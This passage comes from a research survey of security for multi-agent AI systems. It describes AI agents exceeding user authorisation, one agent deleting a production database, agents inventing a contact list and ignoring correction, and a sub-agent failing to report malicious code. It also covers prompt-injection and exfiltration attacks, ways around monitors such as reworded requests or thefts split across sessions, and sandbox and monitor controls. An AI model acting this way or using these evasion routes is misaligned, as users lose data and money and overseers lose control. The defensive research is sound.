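In longer runs, agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in nine with it. All nine leaks came from the code-review task, in which the worker's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. DelegateGuard allowed the worker to post there, and the worker included secret data in the comment.

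Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can close the gap, because its decisions depend only on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants. A harmless comment and one that contains the secret can match on all of these, so a monitor that allows the first must also allow the second. A program that reads the outgoing text could tell them apart. But the one the researchers tested, which blocked any text containing the secret, also stopped four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involve sending confidential material to people entitled to it.

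DelegateGuard and a simple list of permitted destinations each allowed three data leaks in 26 attacks. This test may understate DelegateGuard's protection because it let agents label their own data, which the design forbids. In ten other cases, an agent acted after a cancellation or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard's grants blocked all ten, while the simple list allowed them.

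The whole system also depends on the first grant. When the researchers added one outside destination to it, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of the 45 basic attacks succeeded.

### Bounded Agents

An agent allowed to read confidential documents and email outsiders can steal the documents without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes to prevent this by checking each action against what the agents have already done.

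In this model, an agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not take (X). At each handover, the system combines the parent's scope with the scope that the sub-agent's role allows:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The first three parts follow the intersection rule. The lists of banned combinations merge instead, so a sub-agent inherits every prohibition and can't remove any.

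The chain also has a budget that limits things such as computing cost, irreversible actions and possible damage. The developer scores each resource's potential for damage from 0 to 1. Muruaga's examples include 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document, 0.72 for a customer record and 0.88 for a company's main database.

Suppose an orchestrator starts with a damage limit of 1.0 and has used 0.2. The remaining 0.8 lets it reach everything in the list except the database. By default, each handover cuts the limit to 70% of its previous value, and the orchestrator's usage counts against the sub-agent's limit. The sub-agent therefore has 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 left, which is enough to reach the calendar entry and the document but not the customer record.

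Before every action, a program outside the model makes six checks:

1. The agent belongs to this chain.
2. The action is within the agent's scope and budget, and completes no banned combination.
3. The request belongs to the current task.
4. Someone has approved the action, if its possible impact is high.
5. The log is available to record it.
6. The action fits the purpose that the user declared at the start.

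Muruaga proves that, under this design, the set of resources an agent could damage never grows from one agent to the next, though it may stay the same unless the developer tightens the limits. Muruaga also proves that no series of permitted actions can lead to an outcome the policy forbids.

The second result has demanding assumptions. For every forbidden outcome, the developer must have banned at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The list of banned pairs must stay fixed during the session. The system must also check actions one at a time. Otherwise, one agent could read a confidential file while another sent an email, and both checks could pass before either action appeared in the history.

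Muruaga first tested the rules on InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 attacks on agents that use tools. The table shows the share of attacks that the rules failed to block:

| Banned combinations | Data theft | Direct harm |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| One pair missing | 39.9% | 82.0% |
| Complete list | 0% | 60.4% |

Data theft takes at least two steps, reading the data and sending it, so a complete list of banned combinations stops it. Most of the direct-harm attacks need only one permitted action, such as a payment to the wrong person, so they involve no combination to ban.

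A second test used AgentDojo, the benchmark Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES. Muruaga inserted the attacker's action immediately after the agent's first legitimate step, so the result did not depend on whether the model could resist the attack. The success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to 0% in all four of the benchmark's areas. For destructive actions it fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and for unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task.

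This protection made the agents less useful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions.

These benchmarks mostly test one agent at a time, so they provide much better evidence for the banned combinations than for the limits on delegation. Muruaga tested delegation in 99 scripted chains with two to eight handovers, and all gave the expected result. In a direct comparison on AgentDojo, an earlier system called Progent, with handwritten policies, also stopped every attack, and its agents completed about as many tasks.

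An attacker can also evade the history check by splitting the work across sessions. If an agent reads the secret in one session and sends it in the next, the second session starts with an empty record, so the system allows both steps.

### SentinelAgent

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, describes a system for US government agencies, where a task may pass from one agency to a contractor and on to another agency. A central program, the Delegation Authority Service, must approve and sign every handover. It enforces seven properties, which also make sense for the Lisbon trip:

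| Property | What it would mean for the trip |
|---|---|
| Authority never grows | The booking agent can't do more than the orchestrator |
| The original intent survives | Each sub-task still serves the trip |
| Policies carry over | A privacy rule set at the start still binds the booking agent |
| The chain is traceable | An auditor can follow a payment back to the traveller |
| Violations are contained | After a violation, agents further down lose their authority |
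| Only listed calls go through | The booking agent can't call the refund service |
| Only listed outputs come back | A booking produces a confirmation, not a profile of the guest |

Six of these properties depend on fixed rules. To test them, Patil described the design in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system can move from one state to another. A program then checked all 2,744,789 states that a model of limited size could reach and found no violations.

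This result is good evidence that the design has no logical gap, at least at that size. It doesn't rule out a mistake in the roughly 350 lines of code that implement the design, and it depends on the lists of permitted calls and outputs being right.

The remaining property, intent, can't be checked with a fixed rule, because the service has to interpret ordinary language. It first looks for suspicious words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then judges whether the sub-task contradicts the user's goal. If the model finds a contradiction but the text contains routine words such as "verify" and no suspicious ones, the service still lets the sub-task through.

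The unmodified model detected 1.7% of malicious sub-tasks. After Patil tuned it on 190 examples of government delegation, it detected 88.3%, but when used alone it wrongly flagged 12.3% of legitimate ones. In a separate test in which attackers carefully reworded their requests, the intent check caught only 13%.

Some requests don't contain enough information for any checker to judge them. Patil lists eight such requests, including one for a demographic analysis of who uses a service. An agency could use the same wording whether it wanted the analysis to plan its resources or to discriminate against some of the users.

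On Patil's benchmark of 516 scenarios, the full system caught all 150 attacks and raised no false alarms. The lists of permitted calls and outputs did equally well without the intent check, which mainly helped by stopping some attacks before an agent received any authority. Patil acknowledges designing both the benchmark and the defence, and using attacks that at least one of the checks could catch. An independent set of attacks would be a much harder test.

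### Guessing at limits that nobody stated

Commercial coding agents also use language models to decide whether the user has authorised an action. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in three such agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The checkers approved many actions that went beyond what the user had authorised: 54% in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code.

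Stronger models did not reliably help. In 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tools' output. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old test files without saying to delete only her own.

When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the same actions, compared with 67% to 92% in a repeat of the original test. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents redid the tasks with the rules provided, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. This supports the explicit grants that all three systems use, since even a learned check works much better when someone has written down the limits.

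### Cancelling authority that agents have passed on

If the traveller calls off the trip, the cancellation should reach every agent that received authority from her. Cascading revocation does this by withdrawing a grant together with all the grants derived from it. In DelegateGuard, an agent can't act once anyone has withdrawn a grant that its own derives from, even if the agent only resumes work later. SentinelAgent's checks depend on the risk of the action. Its central service approves each high-risk action, such as a deletion, just before it happens. For medium-risk actions, agents check for cancellations at intervals, so a few actions may still go ahead after the traveller cancels.

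Ordinary frameworks offer less control over stopping work. According to *Airlock* (2026), CrewAI has no command to stop or cancel a run, and A2A attempts cancellation but does not guarantee success. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received their messages continue working after a cancellation. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which measured how well such controls work, calls work that continues after its task has ended a "cancellation orphan".

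Withdrawing an agent's authority may not stop actions it has already scheduled. If the booking agent has queued a payment, the payment service may process it after the agent has stopped and its token has become invalid. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a "fence", a check at the last point where the service can still refuse the action. In their tests, a scheduled action went through after an ordinary cancellation, and also after the system had withdrawn the authority at its source, but failed once the service had a fence. When a service can't confirm what happened to a request, their system reports the outcome as unknown.

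Revocation can also go too far. Suppose agents A and B each delegate to C, which delegates to D. If A withdraws its grant, C and D should keep working for B, but a simple cascade would cut them both off. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose their authority as those that a chain of valid grants could reach before the change but not after it:

lost = reachable before − reachable after.

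Nobody loses authority if only A or only B withdraws, but C and D lose theirs if both do. The system has to consider the two withdrawals together, because a program that handled them separately would revoke nothing. Liu and colleagues replayed workflows built with LangGraph and found 320 cases in which their method preserved a shared agent that a simple cascade would have cut off.

DelegateGuard should avoid this mistake, because each of its grants has only one parent. If C holds one grant from A and another from B, it loses only the first when A's work is cancelled. But Zhu and Wang warn that a shared agent must not finish that work under B's authority.

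### Trust, damage and cost

| | DelegateGuard | Bounded Agents | SentinelAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must trust | The monitor, the data labels and the first grant | The program that checks actions, the approval service, the log and the list of banned combinations | One central service and its lists of calls and outputs |
| What a hijacked model can still do | Misuse anything in its grant, including a permitted public destination | Take a single harmful action within its scope | Misuse a permitted call that returns a permitted type of output |
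| Time per check | 1–2 millionths of a second | Under 0.25 thousandths of a second in 99% of cases | About 20 thousandths of a second, mostly for the intent check |
| Measured loss of usefulness | None in 45 longer runs | 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points | No false alarms in 366 legitimate scenarios |

Even SentinelAgent's check takes much less time than a typical call to a large model, so speed is not a reason to prefer one of these systems over another.

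The figures for usefulness are harder to compare. Tran-Truong et al. and Patil each wrote the legitimate tasks used to test their own systems, so their policies could fit those tasks closely. Muruaga used a public benchmark and a capable model, so the loss of usefulness in that test is probably a better guide to what a company should expect.

SentinelAgent concentrates the most trust in one place. If an attacker takes over its central service, none of the seven properties holds. Patil simulated a version with three copies of the service, two of which had to sign every handover. This version kept working when one copy crashed or produced false signatures. The other two systems also fail if an attacker takes over the program that runs their checks, but their results suggest that a badly written policy is a more likely problem. One extra destination or one missing pair was enough to let many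 attacks through.

### Permitted actions, wrong reasons

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term "capability misuse" for a permitted action that doesn't serve the task. Its example is a cooking assistant that looks up a user's medical records when she only asked for recipes. Denying the assistant access to the records would prevent this, and it could still do its job.

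Narrowing an agent's permissions is harder when its task requires a dangerous one. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes an agent that deletes a company's main database to free up storage. The agent needs permission to delete something, so the developer could exclude the database by name, but would also have to think of every other file that matters.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) addresses part of this problem by checking where the details of an action come from. Like DelegateGuard, AgentCap issues limited grants that can only shrink when agents delegate. It also lets a developer mark certain details as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment. The system refuses the payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, but the payment can proceed if the user also mentioned the name.

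This check covers the single-action attacks that Muruaga's system does not. On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 33.2% to 0% with GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% with the older GPT-4o. Without attacks, task completion fell by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 with GPT-4o. Some of the remaining attacks changed a detail that the policy had not marked as sensitive, and others arrived through a field not labelled as untrusted.

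The check would stop a planted instruction from sending the Lisbon traveller's money to a stranger. But she asked for a hotel near a clinic without saying which hotel, so the hotel's name has to come from the web. The developer must either block the booking or trust some source of hotel names, such as a particular booking site.

Suppose the site is trustworthy about names, but a listing gives a false location. The research agent saves a note that the hotel is 200 metres from the clinic, when it is on the other side of Lisbon. The booking agent then pays the hotel €480. This would pass DelegateGuard's checks, because the right agent is sending permitted data to a permitted destination for the stated purpose. It would pass Muruaga's six checks, because the payment is approved and within the budget. It would also pass SentinelAgent's checks, because the call is listed, the confirmation is ordinary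 and the sub-task matches the request. If the system asked the traveller to approve the payment, she would probably see the same false distance and agree.

Muruaga explicitly leaves out "whether a single authorized action is the right one". Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not yet track where data in stored memory came from, such as the false note in the agents' shared memory, and leave this to future work. The €600 limit would still cap the traveller's loss on the booking, but her room would be too far from her dialysis.

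## Delegation between organisations

DelegateGuard, Bounded Agents and SentinelAgent can all stop an action because every agent's tool calls pass through one company's checks. In the Lisbon trip, the company that runs the traveller's assistant could set up such checks for its own agents, but not for the hotel's agent, which runs on the hotel's computers and follows the hotel's rules.

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute classify deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. In the first category, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, either negotiated among themselves or set by a marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet and no authority covers them all.

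The table sorts some of their controls by the three problems of belief, data and authority:

| | One organisation governs all agents | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Fixed forms for handovers, origin labels on shared files, a final check against the user's request | Agreed meanings for key terms, joint tests of the whole system | Treat everything from outside agents as untrusted |
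| Data | Give each agent only what it may pass on, or placeholders instead of real values | Filter outgoing messages, map which data crosses between companies, agree how to respond to a leak | Filter outgoing messages |
| Authority | Narrow it at each handover, check it again before each privileged action, shut down sub-agents with their parent | Confirm terms before a deal, allow a cooling-off period, keep signed logs | Cap spending and actions, limit which outside agents the company's own may deal with |
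| Who can apply the controls | The organisation | Each organisation for its own agents, the group or marketplace for the rest | Each organisation for its own agents, volunteers for any shared services |

Agents can form false beliefs even when an organisation fully controls them. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a convincing name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The agents ran on models from different companies, so mixing models didn't prevent the mistake. A label showing who had made the file, and from what evidence, might have helped.

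When companies share rules, an error in one company's permissions can commit it to a deal with another. In one of the framework's examples, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it agrees to pay more than the new limit. The supplier now has a deal, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have prevented this by making its agent check again before closing, whereas a cooling-off period would have required the marketplace's help.

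No similar remedy exists for data. Once the hotel's agent has learned about the dialysis, the traveller's side can't make it forget.

Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any outside agent on the open internet may be hostile. A company can restrict its own agent tightly, for example to answering questions from a product catalogue, so that a hostile agent gains little. If the company wants a more capable agent, it can adopt voluntary standards that let agents verify one another.

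Those standards need services that mostly don't exist yet. Websites can get free certificates from Let's Encrypt, which nearly everyone trusts, but agents have no equivalent. Without reliable identities, one agent can register under many names and recommend itself, which is called a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Counting recommendations is therefore a poor way to measure trust, though the ratio doesn't prove fraud.

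A company can also enter a less governed setting by accident. It may build a service agent for human customers, who then send their own agents to use it.

The framework is most useful for finding out which controls a company can't apply alone, because Reid and colleagues don't measure how well the controls work or say which ones a company should choose.

### Tasks that pass from agent to agent

A company that can't see inside a partner's agents may still want a record of what they did. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the privacy A2A gives agents makes it harder to find errors, verify work and decide who is liable. They expect working systems to need fuller audit trails than A2A guarantees.

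The signed record that Laws and colleagues proposed provides such a trail for groups of agents that pass a task along without an orchestrator. For the Lisbon trip, a flight agent might book the flights and pass the hotel search to a second agent, which finds a room and passes the payment to a third. No agent has the whole plan, so a malicious agent can change the task for every agent after it.

The researchers tested this on AgentNet, an existing system of this kind, with four agents and 20 puzzles from HiddenBench, which divides the necessary facts among the agents so that none can solve a puzzle alone. They ran each puzzle five times and picked one agent at random to be malicious. With no malicious agent, agents running GPT-6.1 Sol solved 91% of the puzzles and agents running the smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 38%.

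They tried 13 attacks with three different aims:

| Aim | Attacks | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause wrong answers | 5 | 43–100% of solvable puzzles failed | 56–100% of solvable puzzles failed |
| Cause delay and expense | 4 | Took 1.3–2.7 times as long | Took 1.4–3.2 times as long |
| Steal private information | 4 | Obtained 1–94% of the target | Obtained 33–55% of the target |

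These figures count only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in 63% to 74% of runs. The attacks that made every such run fail therefore spoiled about 70% of the puzzles the group would otherwise have solved.

The better model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was not always safer than Qwen3.8-27B. Agents running GPT-6.1 Sol gave a malicious colleague about 94% of the relevant records of their past tasks, compared with 55% for Qwen3.8-27B, which refused more often. But GPT-6.1 Sol revealed only 1% of its standing instructions, compared with 33% for Qwen3.8-27B, probably because its developers had trained it to keep them secret. The group still solved 83% to 90% of the puzzles during the thefts, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

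### A signed record of every handover

The defence makes each agent sign a record of its step. In simplified form, the record for step i is

record_i = (task, sender, receiver, work done, work left, H(record_{i−1})).

H is a hash function, which turns a text into a short code. Changing the text changes the code, so nobody can alter, remove or reorder an earlier step without breaking the chain. The user signs the first record, which lists the permitted agents and sets a deadline. Checking the signatures takes negligible time compared with running the models.

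Four of the 13 attacks tamper with the signed task or its history, and the next agent detects them immediately. An auditor still can't tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is making a false accusation, so it blames both. The same happens when a task disappears between two agents.

In the other nine attacks, the malicious agent follows the protocol but behaves badly, for example by passing on a false result. A language model reads the finished record to identify the culprit in these attacks. It named the right agent 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the attack. The 98% average that Laws and colleagues report also includes the four attacks for which the record points to two agents.

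These results depend on an unusual instruction. The researchers told the auditing model that exactly one agent was malicious and that it had to name one even if none looked guilty. They argue that a user would call in the auditor only after suspecting an attack, but an honest mistake can also raise suspicion. The Qwen3.8-27B group failed 62% of the puzzles with no attacker present, and an auditor with these instructions would blame an honest agent whenever it audited one of those failures. Conversely, if an attacker steals records but the user still receives a correct answer, the user has little reason to request an audit.

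The record also conflicts with data fencing. It travels with the task, so each agent receives the full account of earlier steps. If the flight agent mentions the dialysis when it hands over the hotel search, the payment agent can read that too. Companies would need a way to hide parts of the record without breaking the chain, similar to the partial disclosure that some IETF drafts propose for OAuth tokens.

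### When stopping an agent hurts its user

A record of who broke a rule doesn't help a user whose task has stopped halfway. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes someone who asks an assistant to secure a rented flat. The assistant is allowed to pay a holding deposit and send the documents the application requires. After it pays, the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects the excessive request and stops the process.

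The monitor protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit and receives only an error message. Someone dealing with the agency in person could have argued, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy, but the monitor did not let the user make that choice.

Bhatia and Neuman trace part of the problem to what one company's agent can tell another's. A spending limit is easy to pass on, because the recipient can check a payment against it. An estimate of what the user wants is much harder to pass on. Suppose the traveller's assistant is 90% confident that she would accept a certain room, and it attaches that score to the booking request. The hotel's agent can respond in three ways:

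- It can trust the score without knowing how the assistant calculated it.
- It can make its own estimate without having seen the conversation.
- It can ask for the conversation, which mentions her dialysis.

Researchers have concluded that a score alone is worse than no score if the recipient trusts it without checking it. Without a score, the recipient at least knows it has to judge for itself. SentinelAgent can check intent along a whole delegation chain only because one authority oversees that chain.

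They also object to calling intent "verified", even within one company. A system can confirm afterwards that a payment stayed within its limit, but nobody can observe what the user meant. A user who doesn't complain about a booked room may only be tolerating it. Agents should therefore report separately whether an action followed the rules and how likely it is to match the user's wishes. The confidence required for an action should depend mainly on whether someone can undo it.

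As a remedy, Bhatia and Neuman propose adapting the saga, a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a long process with an action that reverses it. Some planning software for agents already uses sagas, but the company that makes the plan keeps it and passes only the token granting permission to the next company. Bhatia and Neuman would put the reversing action in the token, so that permission to reserve a room would come with permission and instructions to cancel the reservation.

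A token cannot recover a deposit that the agency is entitled to keep. One proposal for such cases is that the system ask the user before it stops, and briefly summarise what it has finished, what is pending and what nobody can reverse.

Easy reversals could make developers careless about checking intent beforehand. One proposed deterrent is to count each reversal against the reputation of the agent that caused it. The concern about carelessness is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the effect in working systems.

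### How far the argument holds

The paper offers arguments and no experiments, and its claim about scores seems too strong for companies that deal with each other regularly. A lender can use a credit score without seeing the borrower's bank statements, because it can compare past scores with past repayments. A hotel chain could likewise compare an assistant's scores with how many of its bookings guests later disputed. Bhatia and Neuman would answer that disputes measure what guests tolerate, not what they wanted. But the hotel mainly needs to know whether the guest will stand by the booking, and past disputes are good evidence of that. This argument fails for an agent that the hotel has never dealt with, or for one that can return under a new name.

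An assistant can also send specific conditions instead of a score. The traveller could sign a request for a refundable room within 500 metres of a certain address, costing at most €600. The hotel's agent could check each condition without reading her conversation, although the address might still hint at the clinic. Reid and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has enough money without revealing the balance. Written limits also helped the permission checkers that Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested. However, such limits can't cover a preference the traveller didn't think to mention.

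The case for asking the user before stopping is stronger, but a dishonest agency could exploit the practice. It could take a deposit and then demand private data when the user, with money at stake, is more likely to agree. A monitor that always refuses makes this trick pointless. As a compromise, users could decide in advance which data the assistant must never send, and be asked only about the rest. The user may also be asleep when the question arrives, a problem that Bhatia and Neuman do not resolve.

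The order of the steps matters too. The assistant could have asked the agency for a complete list of required documents before paying anything. An honest agency would probably provide one, and the assistant could then have withdrawn without losing money. Asking first wouldn't stop a dishonest agency from changing its demands later.

A token with a cancellation instruction wouldn't help against a dishonest agency either, because the agency holds the money and can ignore the instruction. A marketplace rule that makes deposits refundable for a day would work better, since the marketplace can enforce it, but such rules are available only where companies share some governance. Even then, Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that nobody has settled which company is legally responsible for carrying out a remedy. A hijacked agent could also misuse permission to cancel, for instance by cancelling a genuine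 booking.

### Deciding what to hand over

Some of these losses are easier to avoid before an agent delegates anything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) is a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should decide what to delegate and to whom. It argues that, besides dividing up work, the delegating agent must pass on authority and responsibility, define roles and limits, make the purpose clear and have some basis for trusting the recipient.

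How much trust and supervision a task needs depends on its features. Tomašev and colleagues list 11, three of which bear directly on the Lisbon trip:

| Feature | Safer to delegate | Riskier to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| How easily someone can check the result | Converting a price into dollars | Choosing a pleasant neighbourhood |
| Whether someone can undo the action | Drafting an email to the hotel | Paying a non-refundable deposit |
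| How much private context the task needs | Looking up flight times | Arranging a trip around dialysis |

The agent then has four options. It can do the task itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, use an outside agent that has earned its trust, or try an unknown one. The best choice depends on the resources each option requires and how confident the agent is in it. An unknown agent might be good enough to convert a price, because the assistant can easily check the answer. A trusted agent or a person should handle the deposit.

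Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from management research. This is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. For current models, it includes almost anything that their safety training and standing instructions don't forbid. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass through every agent in a long delegation chain, because no single request looks bad enough to refuse.

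They propose that agents question requests that are allowed but ambiguous, by asking either the delegating agent or a person. Before giving up on the application in the rental example, the assistant might have asked the agency why it needed a full bank history.

A sub-agent may tend not to object, especially if training has made it agreeable. Researchers in aviation and medicine have found that junior staff sometimes stay silent when a senior colleague makes a mistake. Similarly, a coding agent in Triedman and colleagues' tests didn't report malicious code to its orchestrator.

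The proposal remains largely untested. Laws and colleagues note that it warns about errors spreading down long chains but doesn't evaluate any concrete attack or defence. Experiments suggest that two of its requirements will be hard to meet. The first is that trust should match an agent's real abilities, but Mao and colleagues found that false model names could change whose advice an orchestrator obtained. The second is that agents must notice when a request doesn't fit the user's purpose, but SentinelAgent's intent check missed most such requests when they were carefully reworded.

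Frequent questions also tire the person answering them, and Tomašev and colleagues stress the need to find out how many agents one person can reliably supervise.

### Comparing security frameworks

A company that can't inspect a partner's agents can at least ask which security framework the partner follows. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) scored 16 frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats. OWASP's guidance on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3% of the threats. This figure seems to include partial coverage, because the paper also states that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category.

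The frameworks were weakest on unpredictable agent behaviour, with an average score of 1.23 out of 3, and on data leakage, with 1.34. Five of the threats were not covered by any framework.

The ranking depends heavily on the list of threats, which Nguyen and colleagues drafted with generative AI. The model generated about 1,700 candidates, which one certified specialist in AI agents first reviewed before the team organised them into the final 193. A framework loses points for omitting any threat on the list, even one that causes little harm in practice. A high score applies only to the guidance, so the company would still need evidence that its partner follows it.

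## Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents

A company can build much stronger barriers when it runs every agent. In November 2026, Anthropic published an account of a team of 1,000 agents, all under its own control, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Formalising his proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, in which a program can check every step.

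Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an earlier 11-day run in which Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The run used dozens of agents and a platform called Prove2Me, which kept track of the unproved pieces. Previous attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project.

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. It took 28.7 hours and used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first run. The proof was a seventh as long as the first run's.

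The larger team wasn't the only reason for this success. The agents ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (smaller results used in a proof) from the first run. They also had a one-sentence sketch of the route and a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones).

### One lead and 999 helpers

The researchers told one agent, the lead, to split up the problem and assign the parts to the other 999. They told the others to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear. Beyond that, the agents had to organise themselves, although the software reminded the lead 19 times how much time was left.

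Each agent worked in a sandbox on its own virtual machine, with no internet access. Using separate machines also helped avoid resource shortages. When the researchers put 100 agents on a single machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

Each sandbox connected to the outside only through a gateway, which passed requests to the Claude model, a shared code repository and a shared database. Each agent had its own branch of the repository, a separate version it could change without disturbing the others. It submitted finished proofs to the main branch, where a grader checked them. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

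### A program that decides what is correct

Lean is the most important part of this design for epistemic integrity. It rejects a helper's faulty proof no matter how many other agents endorse it. This matters because a thousand copies of one model may share the same blind spots, so their agreement would be weak evidence that a proof is correct.

Lean doesn't check whether a statement means what people think it means, so a correct proof of the wrong theorem would pass. That risk is small here because the theorem is stated in one line that a mathematician can read. According to Anthropic's technical report, that line was the only mathematics people wrote in the first run. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's. A badly chosen intermediate statement could waste work, but it couldn't make the final theorem false, because Lean checks every step the theorem depends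 on.

Lean doesn't check the notes in the database either. A helper could wrongly log a task as finished or describe a promising approach as a dead end. The team might then take longer or never finish, but Lean would still reject a false proof.

Few tasks can be checked as reliably as a proof. A proof may be very hard to find, but a program can check it without trusting whoever wrote it. If the research agent in the Lisbon trip saves a note that a hotel is 200 metres from the clinic, a program can measure the distance on a map, but the result will be wrong if the listing gives the wrong address. No program can reliably determine whether a guest's review is honest.

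### A barrier around the whole team

The sandboxes and gateway limited what could leave the system. A helper couldn't email a file to a stranger, because the gateway connected it only to the model, the repository and the database.

This barrier surrounds the whole team, unlike the controls that keep customers' data apart on a shared service. Inside it, the agents shared a repository and a database. That suited the task because the mathematics wasn't private and Anthropic had already published the first proof. A travel company whose customers' agents shared a database would also need barriers between each customer's data.

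The 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which Anderson discusses, is evidence that agents can influence one another through unplanned shared channels.

### Assigning work without new permissions

The lead decided who worked on what, but every agent had the same kinds of tools, so assigning a lemma gave an agent little or no new authority. In the Lisbon trip, by contrast, the orchestrator gives the booking agent permission to spend the traveller's money.

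Martin presents the database entries as a way to coordinate the work, but they could also show which agent claimed a task and which one finished it. Delegation tracking would have to cover permissions as well. Permissions matter less for a lemma than for a payment, because the grader can check a proof without knowing who authorised it.

### Groups without a proof checker

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes groups of agents whose work was harder to check. In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid.

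Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. But roughly half of the group's findings were outside the code the separate agents were told to search. Within that code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. They had only 12 findings in common, so a company might benefit from using both.

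The agents did worse when their work depended on one another's. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files.

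Making one agent the chief executive didn't help much, so having a lead probably doesn't explain the Fermat team's success. The team more likely succeeded because a mathematical statement specifies exactly what a helper has to deliver, unlike a request for an enjoyable quest.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch the same name. When agents had to share a queue for computing jobs and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

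Two further experiments tested how agents weigh what others tell them. In the first, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Anthropic ran this 400 times with each model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. No agent lied in this test, but agents either kept the decisive facts to themselves or shared them without changing the others' minds.

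In the other experiment, one agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes gave false reports. As the false reports became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

It would be difficult to fix both problems by making agents more or less trusting. A more sceptical agent would catch more lies, but it might also dismiss the one colleague who knows the decisive fact. Anthropic concludes that the models understand in the abstract that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but don't act on this unless prompted. The Fermat team could largely avoid the problem because Lean checked which proofs were correct.

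### Conflicting instructions

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents receive incompatible orders. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

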